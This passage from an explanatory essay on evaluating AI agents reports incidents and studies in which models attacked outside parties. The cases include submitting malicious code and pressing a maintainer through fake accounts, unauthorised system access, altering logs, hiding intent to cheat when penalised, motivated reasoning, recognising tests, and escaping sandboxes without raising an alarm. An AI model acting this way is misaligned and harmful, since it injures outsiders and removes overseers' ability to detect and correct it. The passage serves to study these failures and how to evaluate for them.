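AISI also had an incident that month, while running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Claude Mythos 5, which ran the challenge 43 times. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

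*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an isolated event, using 100 simulated scenarios that never touched the real internet. Each scenario gave a model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
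|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but its reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

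XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic says better training may explain the improvement in its models, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. The possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model stays within its limits) appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models.

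A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Opus 5 would attack in 60% of runs, like Mythos 5, whenever it did not recognise the test, and never when it did. For the overall rate to be 1%, it must have recognised a share s of the tests:

0.60 × (1 − s) = 0.01, which gives s ≈ 98%

That is a lot but possible, since Mythos 5.2 considered the question in 96% of runs on another test. But a model that briefly wonders about a test in its reasoning may not always act on the thought. The newer models also mostly wrote that they held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Better training therefore probably explains part of the fall. The replay can't show how much, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

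GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate its tendency to attack. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have attacked less if it had believed the targets were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence, partly because models also state that they are in a simulation when they are not.

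Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation company had told the models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell when it is in one.

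### Rule traces and written reasoning

If a system's behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour in use, evaluators might hope to learn more from the reasons it gives. MYCIN answered the commands WHY and HOW by printing the same rules its engine was using, so its answer could not leave out a rule that had produced a conclusion.

The trace did not show how much each detail mattered. MYCIN's team checked that separately by altering the program and rerunning the meningitis cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the advice hardly changed over a wide range of settings for the certainty factors. So although RULE545's .75 for *E. coli* was part of the explanation, its exact value probably made little difference to the treatment.

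A language model generates its written reasoning one token at a time, just as it generates its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this reasoning is still informative. Complicated planning needs working memory to hold intermediate results, and in the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text the model writes, though a short series does not. Consistent with this, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and that monitors reading the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions.

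Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without writing a working program. When they also penalised it for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, such statements largely disappeared, but the model kept cheating and hid its intention. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. A developer could also have hidden rules from MYCIN's users by deleting them from its printouts, but the change would have been visible in the program.

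Models also need the written steps less than they used to. In research published in December 2026, AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The research does not show how often models leave things out without being asked.

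Like AISI, the developers report that their newer models are harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Google DeepMind, as quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but still considers the reasoning legible and informative.

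Evaluators can question a model, as MYCIN users did by typing WHY, but its answer may not match what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped Mythos 5's worst run just before the attack and edited the summary it was working from, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once about four had been added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Only adding a section that told it not to attack made much difference, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

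Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". It can make a harmful action look acceptable to anyone who reads the reasoning to check for bad intentions.

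Written reasoning is still worth reading, and both incident investigations depended on it. But evaluators have to test it as MYCIN's team tested the certainty factors, by changing something and running the system again.

### What the proposed remedies have achieved

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI built its replay from the records of a real run, and most of the models rarely stated that the tool results were fake. The method failed with GPT-6 Astra, which recognised the simulation so often that the researchers excluded that model from the experiment with the edited summaries.

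Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The July challenge was more realistic than the replay because it used the real internet, which is how Mythos 5 reached a real maintainer. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access in such challenges. Low-risk tasks can be tested more realistically. For example, the shop can replay finished conversations with real customers, as long as it adjusts the dates so that a jacket bought "yesterday" does not have a two-year-old order number.

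A second remedy is to examine a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Anthropic's 43% figure shows that this can reveal signs of recognition that the written reasoning might omit. Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with being tested and rerun the test to measure directly how those signals affect behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The method depends on finding the right signals, and suppressing them may disturb other computations. Tools of this kind also did no better than plain questioning in the audits of models with planted flaws.

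Monitoring an agent in use avoids the difference between test and use, because the cases are real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an example in which Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before wider use inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only during the monitored use that followed.

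However, monitoring finds some problems late. AISI's security team discovered the July incident on the 28th from unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic did not find one of its four incidents, which happened in January 2026, until August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

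Agents can also evade monitors. In another of AISI's December experiments, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

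None of the three remedies has restored the old assumption. Monitoring agents in use comes closest, provided that people check a random sample of cases as well as those a monitor flags. But it can't replace testing before release, because some mistakes are too serious to allow even once.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

The outside judges in MYCIN's third study worked blind to keep bias out of the ratings. Evaluators of agents have another reason to keep the grader separate from the agent, because the agent may try to influence it. The agent should not be able to read the grading code, change the records the grader uses or send it messages.

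The ExploitGym incident shows why the location of records matters. Agents altered some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from other records, and the investigators saw no successful change to them. If those records had been kept with the altered logs, nobody could have reconstructed what happened with much confidence. The shop should likewise count refunds from its payment provider's records, which the agent can't edit, rather than from the agent's reports.

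MYCIN's evaluators only had to disguise the program from the judges, but the shop also has to disguise the test from its agent. It can mix test conversations with live ones, send them through the same channels, and leave the agent's instructions unchanged. It should also avoid telling the agent which conversations people will review, because agents may adjust to that as well. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

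Other parts of the shop's system still satisfy the old assumption. The code that blocks unapproved refunds over $500 checks the order and the manager's approval, and it does the same thing whether or not the agent has recognised a test. The shop can therefore test that code with invented orders, even one with an obviously fake customer name like Jane Test.
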